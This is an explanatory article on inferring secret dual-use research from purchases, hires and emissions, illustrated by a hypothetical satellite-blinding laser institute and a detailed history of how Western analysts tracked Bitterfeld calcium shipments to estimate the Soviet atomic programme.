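# Tracking Dual-Use Research by Its Inputs and Side-Effects: Compute, Materials and Researchers

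## What does it mean to track research by its inputs and side-effects?

Tracking research by its inputs and side-effects means working out what a laboratory is doing without seeing its notebooks. Analysts look at what the laboratory buys, whom it hires and what heat, gas, noise or waste it gives off, then infer which experiments would explain this evidence. Governments have used the method on nuclear programmes since the 1940s, and analysts now also apply it to biology and artificial intelligence.

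This method sometimes works because some parts of research are much easier to hide than others. A director can keep results secret and lie to outsiders about the work's purpose. But an experiment that needs a two-metre mirror also needs people to cast, transport and align the mirror, and outsiders may be able to trace those people through their invoices, employers and former colleagues.

Most of what a laboratory buys is dual-use, meaning that it has ordinary civilian uses as well as uses in weapons or other dangerous work. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) contrasts two definitions of the term. The European Commission and the US export regulations focus on the item, and count goods, software or technology that can serve both civil and military ends. A 2004 report on biology from the US National Academy of Sciences focused on the user, since the same technique can improve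 human life or serve bioterrorism. An item-based definition gives customs officers a list to check, but in biology the list will never be enough, because legitimate and malicious laboratories order the same basic equipment, such as pipettes.

### The reasoning in five steps

In a hypothetical case, a country with a good reputation in astronomy opens an Institute for Astronomical Optics on a dry plateau. Its neighbours, who own satellites, wonder whether the institute does anything besides astronomy.

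The analyst first names the capability they are worried about, in this case a ground-based laser that could blind the camera of a passing satellite. It has to be this specific because "military research" is too broad a category to have a definite list of inputs.

The next step is to list the useful experiments, meaning those whose results would bring the owner closer to the capability. These are the experiments others want to foresee. The institute would have to run a strong beam for many seconds without cracking its mirrors, hold the beam on an object crossing the sky, and correct it for distortion by the air. Astronomers already do the last of these, using weak lasers to measure the distortion so that the telescope can cancel it, so astronomy is a good innocent explanation.

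The third step is to write down what each experiment needs and what it gives off. The laser needs large mirrors with special coatings, a heavy power supply, cooling equipment and engineers who have steered beams before. Suppose only three firms in the world can apply the coatings. That makes the mirrors a bottleneck input, meaning a machine, material or skill that the research cannot do without and that few suppliers provide. A signature is an observable trace that an activity leaves, such as heat, a gas, a tremor or a pattern of purchases. A full-power run on the plateau would warm the cooling ponds, pull electricity from the grid in bursts and require the aviation authority to warn pilots away.

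Then the analyst learns the baseline demand, meaning normal civilian consumption. This work is dull, but the last step is worthless without it, because an unusual purchase stands out only against the baseline. For example, the country's observatories might together have bought four such mirrors in a decade, and their weak lasers might need no more cooling than a restaurant kitchen.

The last step is to look for departures. The institute orders eleven mirrors in eighteen months and installs cooling for a hundred times the usual heat. Two engineers who used to publish every year stop publishing. For each fact, the analyst wants a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. The mirror order would be about as probable if the institute were building a large segmented telescope, so it barely changes the estimate. The cooling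 changes the estimate a good deal, because a telescope would have little use for it.

Published methods follow much the same order. The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), a study for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, starts from an American military capability that an adversary might threaten. It then identifies the technologies that could do so and the observable signs of them, and ends with what collectors should look for. To grade progress, the committee adapted the agency's scale, which uses terms from weather forecasting. At "Futures", analysts have only a roadmap and a list of things to look for. At "Watch", where the plateau institute would sit, they monitor publications for breakthroughs. "Warning" means that the signs point to a prototype, and "Alert" that a known adversary has a working capability. The committee liked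 the scale because it doesn't require predicting dates, and predicted dates are nearly always wrong.

The same study sorts technologies by how hard they are to exploit, from commercial items that need little skill up to projects costing millions or billions of dollars. This ranking is also a fair guide to where tracking inputs can work. A billion-dollar project has suppliers to question and buildings to photograph, while an off-the-shelf purchase looks like ordinary trade. Technologies also become easier to exploit over time. The physicist Robert Rosner notes in the preface to Harris's volume that once-rare tools for high-precision manufacturing have become commodity products.

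The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, has compiled a detailed reference work for the third step. Its Physical Model lists the equipment, materials and techniques used in each stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and rates each one strong, medium or weak according to how specifically it points to that stage. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*, argue that specificity alone is not enough. They would also record how necessary each item is, because two different materials can serve for the same centrifuge part, and a programme that has one doesn't need the other. Some materials also point to no single stage, yet an inspector who found them would always want to know more.

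Finding a highly specific item raises suspicion, while establishing that a laboratory lacks a necessary one lowers it. For example, the institute can't have a laser without coated mirrors, whatever else it has bought. Bottleneck inputs are therefore worth tracking even when many of their buyers are innocent. Reed and Feldman point to another gap. The Physical Model concentrates on industrial-scale plants, and they want it to cover the earlier development and construction more fully. This gap matters more for tracking research than for tracking factories.

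### Flows, concentrations and intentions

A flow is a movement, such as a shipment, a hire or a payment. A concentration is many inputs in one place. An analyst can infer little from one coated mirror crossing a border, but much more from eleven in the same valley, beside a new electrical substation and engineers who know how to use the mirrors, even if every invoice looked routine. Concentration also matters in AI research, where analysts count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand of them in one building can train a single large model, but spread over fifty universities they support fifty modest groups.

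Flow accounting connects the two by comparing how much of an item manufacturers produced with how much analysts can trace to known owners. The difference is the most that could be missing. If the three coating firms made sixty mirrors and analysts can place fifty-four, a hidden project has at most six. This calculation doesn't show where the six are, and it holds only if the production figure is right and the fifty-four haven't moved. For chips, location verification addresses the second condition by checking where a chip is after its sale, using timed network signals or physical inspection.

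All of this is evidence of what the institute could do. Evidence of intent has to come from who funds it, who gives the orders and what the staff believe they are building. *Strategic latency and warning*, a paper on private-sector views of technology intelligence, argues that most technologies of interest carry no ill intent in themselves, so analysts have to study the applications that identifiable people pursue. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, proposed a "nuclear firewall" on similar lines. It would inhibit activities with a strong link to weapons, help those fully consistent with peaceful use, and treat the ones in between according to how much transparency and reassurance the state offers. The plateau institute falls in between. It would count in the institute's favour if its director let visiting astronomers walk through the cooling plant. A refusal would count against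 it only somewhat, because honest laboratories keep secrets too.

Suspicion about intent can also lead analysts to wrongly assume a capacity for which they lack evidence. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, describe how US intelligence judged in 2002 that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Analysts were thinking of Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his deceptions and his obstruction of inspectors. After the invasion, US forces found no such programme.

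### Who does the work

Science and technology intelligence assesses other countries' research and technical abilities. According to the National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022), it emphasizes advances missing from the open literature. Intelligence units doing this work can draw on national technical means, which are satellites, sensors and other methods that a state can use without the watched state's consent.

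Export-control and customs offices often see the flows first because they handle licence applications and shipping declarations, but they struggle with the volume. The Washington Times (2024) reported that various blacklists named about 800 Chinese entities, while Datenna, a private software company, was tracking 500,000 with some sign of military business or defence research. Datenna's managing director, Martijn Rasser, thought a national-security case could probably be made against most of the 500,000, but he recommended cutting the number to about 2,000. That seems right, because a watchlist of 500,000 entities is too long to show officials which ones to examine.

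Treaty inspectors can enter only the buildings that an agreement allows. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA could inspect only the sites that Iraq had declared. It missed a secret weapons programme that, according to the Washington Institute, employed about 20,000 people and cost $10–15 billion. An undeclared site is a facility that its owner has not reported, even though a rule or agreement requires the owner to do so. The IAEA now looks for these sites too, partly by comparing a state's declarations with the Physical Model and with trade records.

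Private researchers work from open sources and may see published science more clearly than government analysts do. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Leveraging the Future Research and Development Ecosystem for the Intelligence Community* (2022), the White House science official Jason Matheny said that tools for open-source analysis are unwieldy on classified computers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology could do such analysis at scale in the open. Some government scientists observe research in person. The US Navy's research office keeps about fifty scientists and engineers abroad, who get to know foreign laboratories by visiting them.

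### How US agencies divide the job

Officials in Washington speak of "red" work, on what rivals are doing, and "blue" work, on what the United States can use itself. In 2022 the National Academies found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, kept the two apart. Its director of science and technology handled blue work, while two smaller offices handled red work and reported to a different deputy. The agencies' own science programmes ran in parallel, and news of a breakthrough in one secret compartment might never reach another. Managers told the committee that the body meant to bring them together did so only superficially.

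This is a serious fault for tracking by inputs, because different agencies hold different pieces of the evidence. One agency knows about the mirrors, another about the engineers, and a third about the warm ponds. The committee recommended appointing a chief technology and innovation officer who would plan open-source and classified collection together.

Events have mostly gone the other way. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, set out to shrink ODNI by nearly half. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she moved the core work of the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other parts of the office, on the grounds that the National Intelligence Council already followed weapons proliferation. She also abolished the Strategic Futures Group, a long-range forecasting unit, and redirected IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, to near-term problems.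 The U.S. Code's section *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* still requires the president to have such a centre, but by September 2026 ODNI's website no longer listed one.

Gabbard left in June 2026, and the acting director, Bill Pulte, made further cuts. That month, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officers on loan had apparently returned to their home agencies. In July, Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Jay Clayton, who took over in August, wants to return the office to its traditional job of coordinating 18 agencies, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026).

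Emerging technology, including AI, has meanwhile become a higher priority. ODNI calls its Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies a top-tier priority. The office covers AI, biotechnology, supply chains and the screening of foreign investment, and now includes IARPA. DiMolfetta reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026) that the National Security Agency planned five new mission centres, to begin in October, with subjects including AI and China. Nuclear and biological proliferation, however, no longer have their own centre, and the coordinating staff has shrunk. It is hard to judge from outside whether the tracking itself has suffered.

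### Three purposes, and how they conflict

Governments track research to get early warning of a project, to deny it supplies, or to check that a state is keeping an agreement. An official seeking early warning would let a shipment of mirrors to an institute proceed and would track it, while one trying to deny supplies would stop the same shipment at the port. An inspector checking an agreement would want the institute to declare it.

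Denial and warning conflict most directly, because cutting off a supply also cuts off the information analysts get from tracking it. Western analysts could follow calcium from Bitterfeld in East Germany to the Soviet bomb project only while the shipments continued. If the coating firms refuse the institute's order, the institute may give up, or it may find another way to build its laser, and then nobody could track the work through the firms' orders.

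Something similar happened in AI after US export rules restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. Chinese engineers tailored their software to the hardware they could get, and outsiders who judged China by its hardware misjudged it. DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that it did not shock most AI researchers, because papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress all along, and that officials talked too seldom to the people who followed these sources. The chip rules may still have slowed China down, but they also made chip counts a worse measure of what it could do.

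One official can be responsible for both purposes. A job notice from ODNI describes a post that leads the agencies' coordination on microelectronics, AI and biotechnology, and on the use of sanctions and export controls. An official in that position can at least weigh the two purposes against each other. The risk is that a blocked shipment counts as a success immediately, while the warning lost by blocking it may go unnoticed for years.

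Under an agreement, a state that declares its suppliers to inspectors also gives its rivals a list of firms to pressure, so it has a reason to declare less. An intelligence service that finds an undeclared site may hesitate to tell the inspectors, because the tip could expose its source.

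## How did analysts follow calcium shipments to the Soviet bomb?

Between 1946 and 1950, American and British analysts followed shipments of calcium metal from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, to a uranium plant near Moscow. They used the amount of calcium to estimate how many reactors the Soviet Union meant to build and came fairly close, but they were badly wrong about when it would have an atomic bomb. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, later described the work in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an article for the CIA's classified journal that the agency has since released.

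The analysts had little choice but to begin in Germany, because the Soviet government built its most important bomb facilities in closed cities that appeared on no map. Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that new residents signed an agreement not to reveal even the names of nearby rivers, and that workers at one plutonium plant didn't know how much plutonium was in the boxes they handed over. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States had no agents on Soviet soil. At Bitterfeld, though, the Soviet managers depended on German engineers, and those who were unhappy could still go to Berlin and tell what they knew.

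A bomb project can use calcium to make uranium metal. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which forms from uranium in a working reactor. The reactors of the 1940s ran on uranium metal, but ore processing yields uranium bound to other elements, such as oxygen. Calcium binds to those elements more strongly than uranium does, so it can remove them and leave the metal.

### The tip and the normal demand

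In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld volunteered to the Americans in Berlin that the former IG Farben chemical works there had just started making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day. Trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon in boxes labelled for Zaporozhe in Ukraine. He wrongly believed that atomic engineers used calcium as a "slowing agent", and the address on the boxes also turned out to be misleading.

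The tip reached people who could recognise its value. Lowenhaupt worked in the intelligence section of the Manhattan District, the US Army organisation that had built the American bomb. The section was then moving to the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA. Its members knew that a Berlin company, Auergesellschaft, had used calcium to make uranium metal for Germany's wartime reactor project, and that the company's uranium specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, had since gone to the Soviet Union with his whole team. They therefore already expected a Soviet uranium plant to need calcium.

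The analysts asked how much calcium the works would make, how pure it had to be, where it was going, and how much calcium ordinary industry used. The army engineers who ran the section were used to thinking in truckloads and man-days, and they wanted numbers they could compare.

Former Bitterfeld employees described the works' usual calcium output and customers. During the war it had made about 5 tons a month of 95% pure calcium for Osram and Philips, which used it to remove the last oxygen and nitrogen from radio tubes. It had also made 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings, and the German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. In the United States, an officer questioned the manufacturers and found that only two firms made the metal and that non-atomic customers bought 3 to 5 tons a year. The British surveyed demand at home and on the continent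 to make sure that calcium wasn't a false clue.

By mid-January 1947 the analysts had confirmed the tip and learned that the Soviet order was for 30 tons a month, twice the output the engineer had described. That is 360 tons a year, or 72 to 120 times what American industry used for non-atomic purposes. The order was less unusual by German standards. Bitterfeld's wartime customers had taken about 25 tons of calcium and calcium alloys a month, so the quantity alone might have meant that the Soviets were rebuilding their railways. The order was suspicious because all 30 tons had to be distilled, and none of the German customers had needed calcium that pure.

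### What the purity limits implied

A reactor keeps running only if enough of the neutrons from each split atom go on to split other atoms. Some impurities, with boron among the worst, absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. Impurities in the calcium can pass into the uranium, so a reactor builder has to avoid even traces of boron that would not matter in railway bearings.

Frank Spedding, who knew the metallurgy of uranium from the American project, gave the analysts a list of the impurities that the United States allowed in its own uranium and calcium. They could compare it with the limits that Soviet officials sent to Bitterfeld. In April 1946 the officials ordered 30 tons a month of more or less ordinary calcium. In October they decided to build a large distillation plant at the works. In November they issued limits based only on how strongly each impurity should absorb neutrons in theory,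 and in February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones.

This was far better evidence than the tonnage, because a reactor builder has to rank impurities by how readily they absorb neutrons and a buyer making radio tubes has no reason to. The likelihood ratio in favour of a reactor programme must have been very large. The analysts also obtained samples of the calcium from a Bitterfeld engineer, who sold his research papers to US Army intelligence. By late 1947 Spedding had tested the samples and found the distilled calcium quite adequate by American atomic standards.

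Distilled calcium was, in Reed and Feldman's terms, highly specific but not necessary. Spedding had told the analysts that the United States normally used magnesium because it was cheaper. The analysts spent a long time on the possibility that the Soviets would switch to magnesium too. There were reports of experimental furnaces at Bitterfeld, and Soviet technicians had taken a close interest in similar ones in North Korea. The theory led nowhere, and Lowenhaupt calls it a "red herring of our own devising".

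For at least a few years, the Soviets could get so much calcium only from Bitterfeld. Early in 1948 an American officer took the Bitterfeld data to Union Carbide, one of the two American producers, whose engineers judged the efficiency of each production stage by comparing it with their own plant. The company's files also held a translated Soviet paper from 1938 about starting a calcium industry. The analysts reasoned that the war would have interrupted any such plans, so the Soviet Union had probably never had a large calcium industry. Bitterfeld's shipments were therefore a fair measure of the whole Soviet supply.

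### Finding the uranium plant

The analysts soon had too many possible destinations for the calcium. Zaporozhe, the address in the original tip, turned out to be receiving equipment from Bitterfeld's magnesium plant. Other reports mentioned air shipments to Leningrad, or calcium plants that the Soviets might build at Magnitogorsk, Kiev or Dzerzhinsk.

Analysts had separate evidence about Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow. They had traced Riehl's team there, and the British had learned that uranium ore was going there from the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia. Lowenhaupt wrote in an earlier essay, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, that a ten-ton wagon of ore left for Elektrostal every ten days.

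Then an American source with access to the Bitterfeld works' records produced a shipping document for three rail cars of calcium that had left on 26 July 1947 for "Elektrostahl Moskau", Post Box 3. Calcium, uranium ore and people who knew how to make uranium metal were now all going to Elektrostal. Because the calcium and the ore were arriving by the carload, the analysts concluded that the town had a factory as well as a research group. Lowenhaupt thought that the document proved this "beyond question", and that the Soviets must at least be trying to build a large reactor for plutonium. One shipping document would not normally justify such confidence, since papers can be false and goods can be sent on, but the analysts had two other reasons, unconnected with Bitterfeld, to expect a uranium plant there.

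Shipments became harder to follow as the Soviets kept changing the names and addresses on them. By 1950 the boxes from Bitterfeld were addressed to "APN 27301, Frankfurt/Oder". A returned German prisoner of war explained that this was a kind of military postal number. It belonged to a labour battalion in the railway yards on the Polish border, which transferred all special atomic goods between European trains and the wider-gauge Soviet ones. Anyone who knew what the battalion did could therefore tell that the calcium was for the atomic programme, even though the address hid its final destination.

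By then the British had an agent at the works who sent them monthly shipping figures, box by box. Lowenhaupt thought that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the Bitterfeld operation as the Soviets did.

### From calcium to reactors

To estimate the size of the Soviet programme, the analysts first calculated how much uranium the calcium could produce. Two atoms of calcium free one atom of uranium, and a uranium atom is about six times as heavy as a calcium atom, so in theory a ton of calcium can yield almost three tons of uranium. Real plants use extra calcium and lose some of the product, so the analysts assumed about two tons. At that rate, 30 tons of calcium a month would produce 60 tons of uranium, or 720 tons a year.

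They then estimated how many reactors the uranium could supply, using as a model the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, which ran at about 250 megawatts each. The analysts reckoned that two such reactors would use about 500 tons of uranium a year, plus 200 tons for the first loading. The first-year total of 700 tons was very close to what the calcium order would support. On 1 June 1947 the section reported that calcium production seemed to indicate two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts.

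In the same report, however, the analysts doubted this result. They believed that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide available and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which seemed too little for a project of that size. They concluded that the programme was "not proceeding well" and had made only enough metal for a small pilot reactor.

The conflict remained two years later. By mid-1949 the analysts put the stockpile of distilled calcium at 680 tons, which could easily have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal. From ore, they estimated a probable 850 tons of uranium and a possible 1,320. If the probable figure was right, more than two-fifths of the calcium would have been left over.

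The analysts mostly sided with the evidence from the ore. Their 1949 estimate assumed either a single 250-megawatt reactor of the Hanford type or a reactor that used heavy water to slow its neutrons. They treated any further reactors as part of the estimate's margin of error.

The Soviets could plausibly have been wasting calcium, or storing it while they still controlled Bitterfeld, but that would have meant a very large surplus of a metal that was difficult to make. At the rounder ratio of two tons of uranium per ton of calcium, the stockpile would have produced 1,360 tons of uranium, almost exactly the figure at the top of the ore range. That was hard to reconcile with the middle of the range, so the natural response would have been to raise the probable ore figure.

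An earlier clue supported the same conclusion. The wagons from Jáchymov to Elektrostal carried about 30 tons of ore a month. Even if that ore had been pure uranium, it would have supplied only half the metal that the calcium order implied. The rest had to be coming from ore that no one had traced.

Much of the uranium ore was probably coming from inside the Soviet Union, where the analysts knew least. In a State Department memorandum attached to the July 1949 estimate, the official R. Gordon Arneson put the ore supply at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. He thought that 470 to 700 tons came from Saxony, Czechoslovakia and other places outside the Soviet Union, which left only 100 to 150 tons a year for all the Soviet mines. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a study by a CIA staff historian, confidence in the low ore figures was based on prewar geological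 surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

In 1956 the analysts learned that the first Soviet production reactor had run at 100 megawatts and that others had followed, for a total of perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. Lowenhaupt thought the estimates "weren't too bad" in quantity. That is a fair judgement of the 1947 estimate of 500 megawatts, which analysts derived directly from the calcium, but a generous one of the 1949 estimate, which was too high for the first reactor and far too low for the whole programme.

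He also regretted missing a hint in the engineering plans. Between October 1946 and March 1947, the Germans at Bitterfeld had designed calcium facilities for the Soviets to build at home. The plant that would supply the raw material had a planned capacity of 15 tons a day, "with the possibility of being doubled". If the whole chain had doubled, the analysts' arithmetic would have given about 1,000 megawatts, which is too high but closer than 250 megawatts to what the Soviets built.

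### Graphite or heavy water

The purity limits were also a clue to the type of reactor, because a reactor that slows its neutrons with graphite, as Hanford's did, needs purer uranium than one that uses heavy water. The final Soviet limits were strict enough for graphite. But the analysts drew no conclusion, because American engineers had learned to make very pure uranium and used it in both types of reactor, and the Soviets might have done the same.

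Other evidence made the analysts lean towards a heavy-water reactor. Arneson wrote that there was "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to produce heavy water, but "not even low grade rumors" of the Soviets making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. He did not rule out a graphite reactor, but he thought that if the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they couldn't have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

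A graphite reactor in the southern Urals made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviets did have a heavy-water programme, but they did not have even a research reactor of that type until 1951. Analysts could see so little of the country that the lack of rumours about graphite was weak evidence. The written limits on the calcium deserved more weight.

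### Stopping the pumps

Tracking the calcium also gave the Americans a chance to disrupt its production. Distillation at Bitterfeld required vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel, and one of the pump makers, Pfeiffer, was in the American zone of Germany. When the analysts learned in mid-1947 that shortages of pumps and steel were holding up production, the US command in Europe stopped all shipments of both to the Soviet zone. American officials had already put vacuum pumps under export control in April 1946, which blocked an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. American and British officers later planned to sabotage the calcium by adding an impurity that absorbs neutrons. Their agent at the works refused to add enough of it, and they gave up the plan after the Soviet bomb test.

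Lowenhaupt did not know whether the export stop had slowed the Soviets. He was sure only that it had forced them and their allies to make a wider range of equipment themselves. Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium between July 1948 and August 1949, and Lowenhaupt thought the most likely reason was that a distillation plant had started up in the Soviet Union. From then on, Bitterfeld's records covered only part of the Soviet supply. The Soviets had ordered plans for their own facilities before the 1947 export stop, so it can't have been their original reason for building them, though it gave them another reason to hurry.

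### Why the date was wrong

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury traces how official American estimates had changed over the previous three years. Most came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, the part of the CIA that combined intelligence from different agencies. The June 1947 figure comes from the section's own report.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
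|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | – |
| December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The office sent out the last of these estimates five days before the test. Its estimates had become more precise but less accurate as it did more analysis.

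The analysts' earliest date was wrong mainly because they misjudged when the first Soviet reactor had started. It began working in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946, but they assumed a date in mid to late 1947. The more realistic purity limits of February 1947 came from experience with that reactor. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to measurements on a small mock-up.

Steury argues that another basic mistake was to use the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one. The dates suggest that this is only half right, because the American timetable was almost exactly accurate but the analysts started it too late. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942, and the first American bomb test was on 16 July 1945, about 31 months later. If the Soviets had taken equally long after starting their first reactor on Christmas Day 1946, they would have tested a bomb in early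 August 1949, about three weeks before they did. The "absolute lower limit" of January 1950 in the June 1947 report is 31 months after the date of the report.

Some of this agreement must be luck, because the two projects were so different. The Soviets had worse ore and a country in ruins, but they knew that a bomb would work, and they had spies inside the Manhattan Project and German specialists. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Until at least July 1950, the Office of Reports and Estimates did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from their spies.

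The most probable date, mid-1953, was a much worse guess than the earliest one. The analysts assumed that the Soviets could at best match the American pace, then added three years for Soviet difficulties, mainly a supposed shortage of ore. During and after the war, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin points out that most people thought uranium was rare only because hardly anyone had looked for it. People who knew about Groves's monopoly tended to predict a later Soviet bomb than people who didn't. Groves himself told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets might need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing for the public in 1946, estimated five years.

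The analysts were right that a uranium shortage would slow the Soviets down, but they overestimated the delay. Groves hadn't allowed for Stalin's power to order prospectors across Central Asia and put the bomb ahead of everything his people needed.

The analysts also failed to bring forward their date for the first Soviet bomb when they raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. In a July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA director Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that earlier estimates of the reserves had been too low. The analysts had therefore raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might make by 1955, to up to 20 if the first came in 1953 or up to 50 if it came in 1950. They should also have expected the first bomb sooner, if a lack of ore had been a reason to expect it late.

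Belief in the export controls was another reason for the late date. In a March 1948 report, analysts assumed the controls were working and had left Soviet atomic plants short of equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the estimates slipped to 1953. Nobody had shown that the controls were having this effect, and the analysts who had followed the pumps most closely couldn't tell whether they were. Any government that tries both to block a project and to predict it runs this risk, because officials who have worked hard to cut off a supply will tend to believe they have succeeded.

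### A failure to combine the evidence

A month after the test, Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained to Hillenkoetter about an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He meant the ore estimates, which rested entirely on geological reasoning. Steury agrees that the agency had collected good evidence and failed to put it together. He adds that the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them about the Soviet bomb. The office was busy with Berlin, the Italian elections and whether Stalin wanted a war.

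Burr's stronger claim that the office failed to consider the calcium evidence seems overstated. The June 1947 report starts from that evidence, and according to Lowenhaupt, the 1948 and 1949 estimates used the Bitterfeld figures as fast as he and his colleagues could compile them. The analysts considered the calcium evidence but gave more weight to the ore evidence.

Their reasons are less certain. Steury suggests that, as scientists, they trusted a geological survey more than a secret agent. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris", since it had not occurred to them that the Soviets might know exactly how much calcium they needed. The calcium figures were the better evidence, because they came from shipping records that the analysts could check against samples and interviews. The ore figures depended on the assumption that the Soviets had found little uranium since the last survey anyone in the West had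 read.

Better use of the calcium evidence would have improved analysts' estimate of the Soviet programme's scale more than their estimate of its timing. Shipments of 30 tons a month were about as consistent with a bomb in 1949 as with one in 1951. To estimate the date, the analysts needed to know when the first reactor had started, and the best sign of that was the change in the purity limits.

American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test within days, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days earlier, the Office of Reports and Estimates had repeated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. In October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months" and hadn't really been surprised. He was counting from mid-1950, which the estimate gave as the earliest possible date. The committee's chairman, Senator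 Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date. Hillenkoetter's defence is weak even on his own figures, because the Soviets had tested about ten months before the date that was supposed to be the earliest possible.

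## Which materials and equipment give a project away?

An input gives a project away when few honest buyers would want it in that amount or quality and outsiders can notice the purchase. The distilled calcium from Bitterfeld was unusual in meeting both conditions. An input is a more useful indicator when it has few other uses, few suppliers and no easy substitute, and when the buyer wants an unusual quantity or purity.

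When only a few firms supply an item, analysts can question all of them, which makes an order easier to notice but no more suspicious.

The lack of a substitute matters most when analysts search for purchases of an item and find nothing. Suppose a project can't do without the item, nobody else buys it, and analysts would notice 80% of purchases. They would find nothing 20% of the time if the project exists and every time if it doesn't. An empty search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which should lower their suspicion a good deal. But if half of all such projects would use a substitute, the ratio rises to 0.6, and an empty search should lower suspicion only a little.

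Five inputs from past programmes score unevenly:

| Input | Few other uses | Unusual quantity or purity | Few suppliers | No easy substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled calcium, Soviet Union, 1947 | Strong at that purity | Strong | Strong: one German works | Weak: magnesium |
| Heavy water, Soviet Union, 1951 | Strong | Strong: only reactors need tons | Strong | Weak: graphite |
| Centrifuge parts, Libya, 2003 | Strong as a set, weaker singly | Strong: parts for thousands of machines | Weak: good machine shops can make many of them | Strong for that design |
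| Growth medium, Iraq, 1988 | Weak | Strong: about 200 years of hospital use | Medium | Weak: a state can make its own |
| Laboratory equipment, Soviet biology, 1970s and 1980s | Weak | Weak: civilian industry hid it | Weak: mostly domestic | Weak |

None of the five passes every test. The first column is the easiest to get wrong. American analysts, for example, wrongly judged that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges.

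### Heavy water and the graphite alternative

In heavy water, a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Laboratories use only small amounts, and in the 1930s a single Norwegian fertiliser works supplied the world's scientists as a sideline. Hardly anyone except a reactor builder wants tons of it, so a large order strongly suggests a reactor project. The absence of such orders doesn't rule one out, because graphite can do the same job in a reactor.

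CIA analysts were still studying Soviet heavy water in 1951, two years after the first Soviet bomb test. The Wilson Center describes a top-secret working paper from that year that tried to establish how much the Soviets had been able to make between 1940 and 1948. The analysts knew the Soviets could produce it on a large scale, but they still did not know that Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, had told Stalin in 1946 his team would use graphite because it was quicker.

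The Soviets may have wanted heavy water as insurance. Glenn Seaborg, who discovered plutonium, wrote in his journal in 1942 that a heavy-water reactor was "the best second line of defense" for the American project. A country that is unsure of its main method has good reason to fund another, so when analysts find a bottleneck input, it may belong to the backup method rather than the main one.

Whether a project can substitute one material for another also depends on what its scientists believe will work. According to the Nuclear Museum, French and German scientists ruled out graphite early on because the samples they measured were too impure. Germany's wartime project therefore needed heavy water, which made the Norwegian works a bottleneck. Because of a German laboratory's mistake, heavy water was a much better guide to German plans than to Soviet ones.

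In 1958, CIA analysts concluded from a shortage of heavy water that the Soviets planned no large heavy-water power station in the near future. They knew of two Soviet heavy-water plants with a combined capacity of about 100 tons a year, and a Soviet journal had reported that an average power station of this type needed 100 to 250 tons. This was sounder than the earlier reasoning, since a heavy-water station cannot run on graphite. But the two plants could have filled one station in one to two and a half years, so the shortage alone would only have delayed it. To rule one out, the analysts also had to assume that other users would take most of the output.

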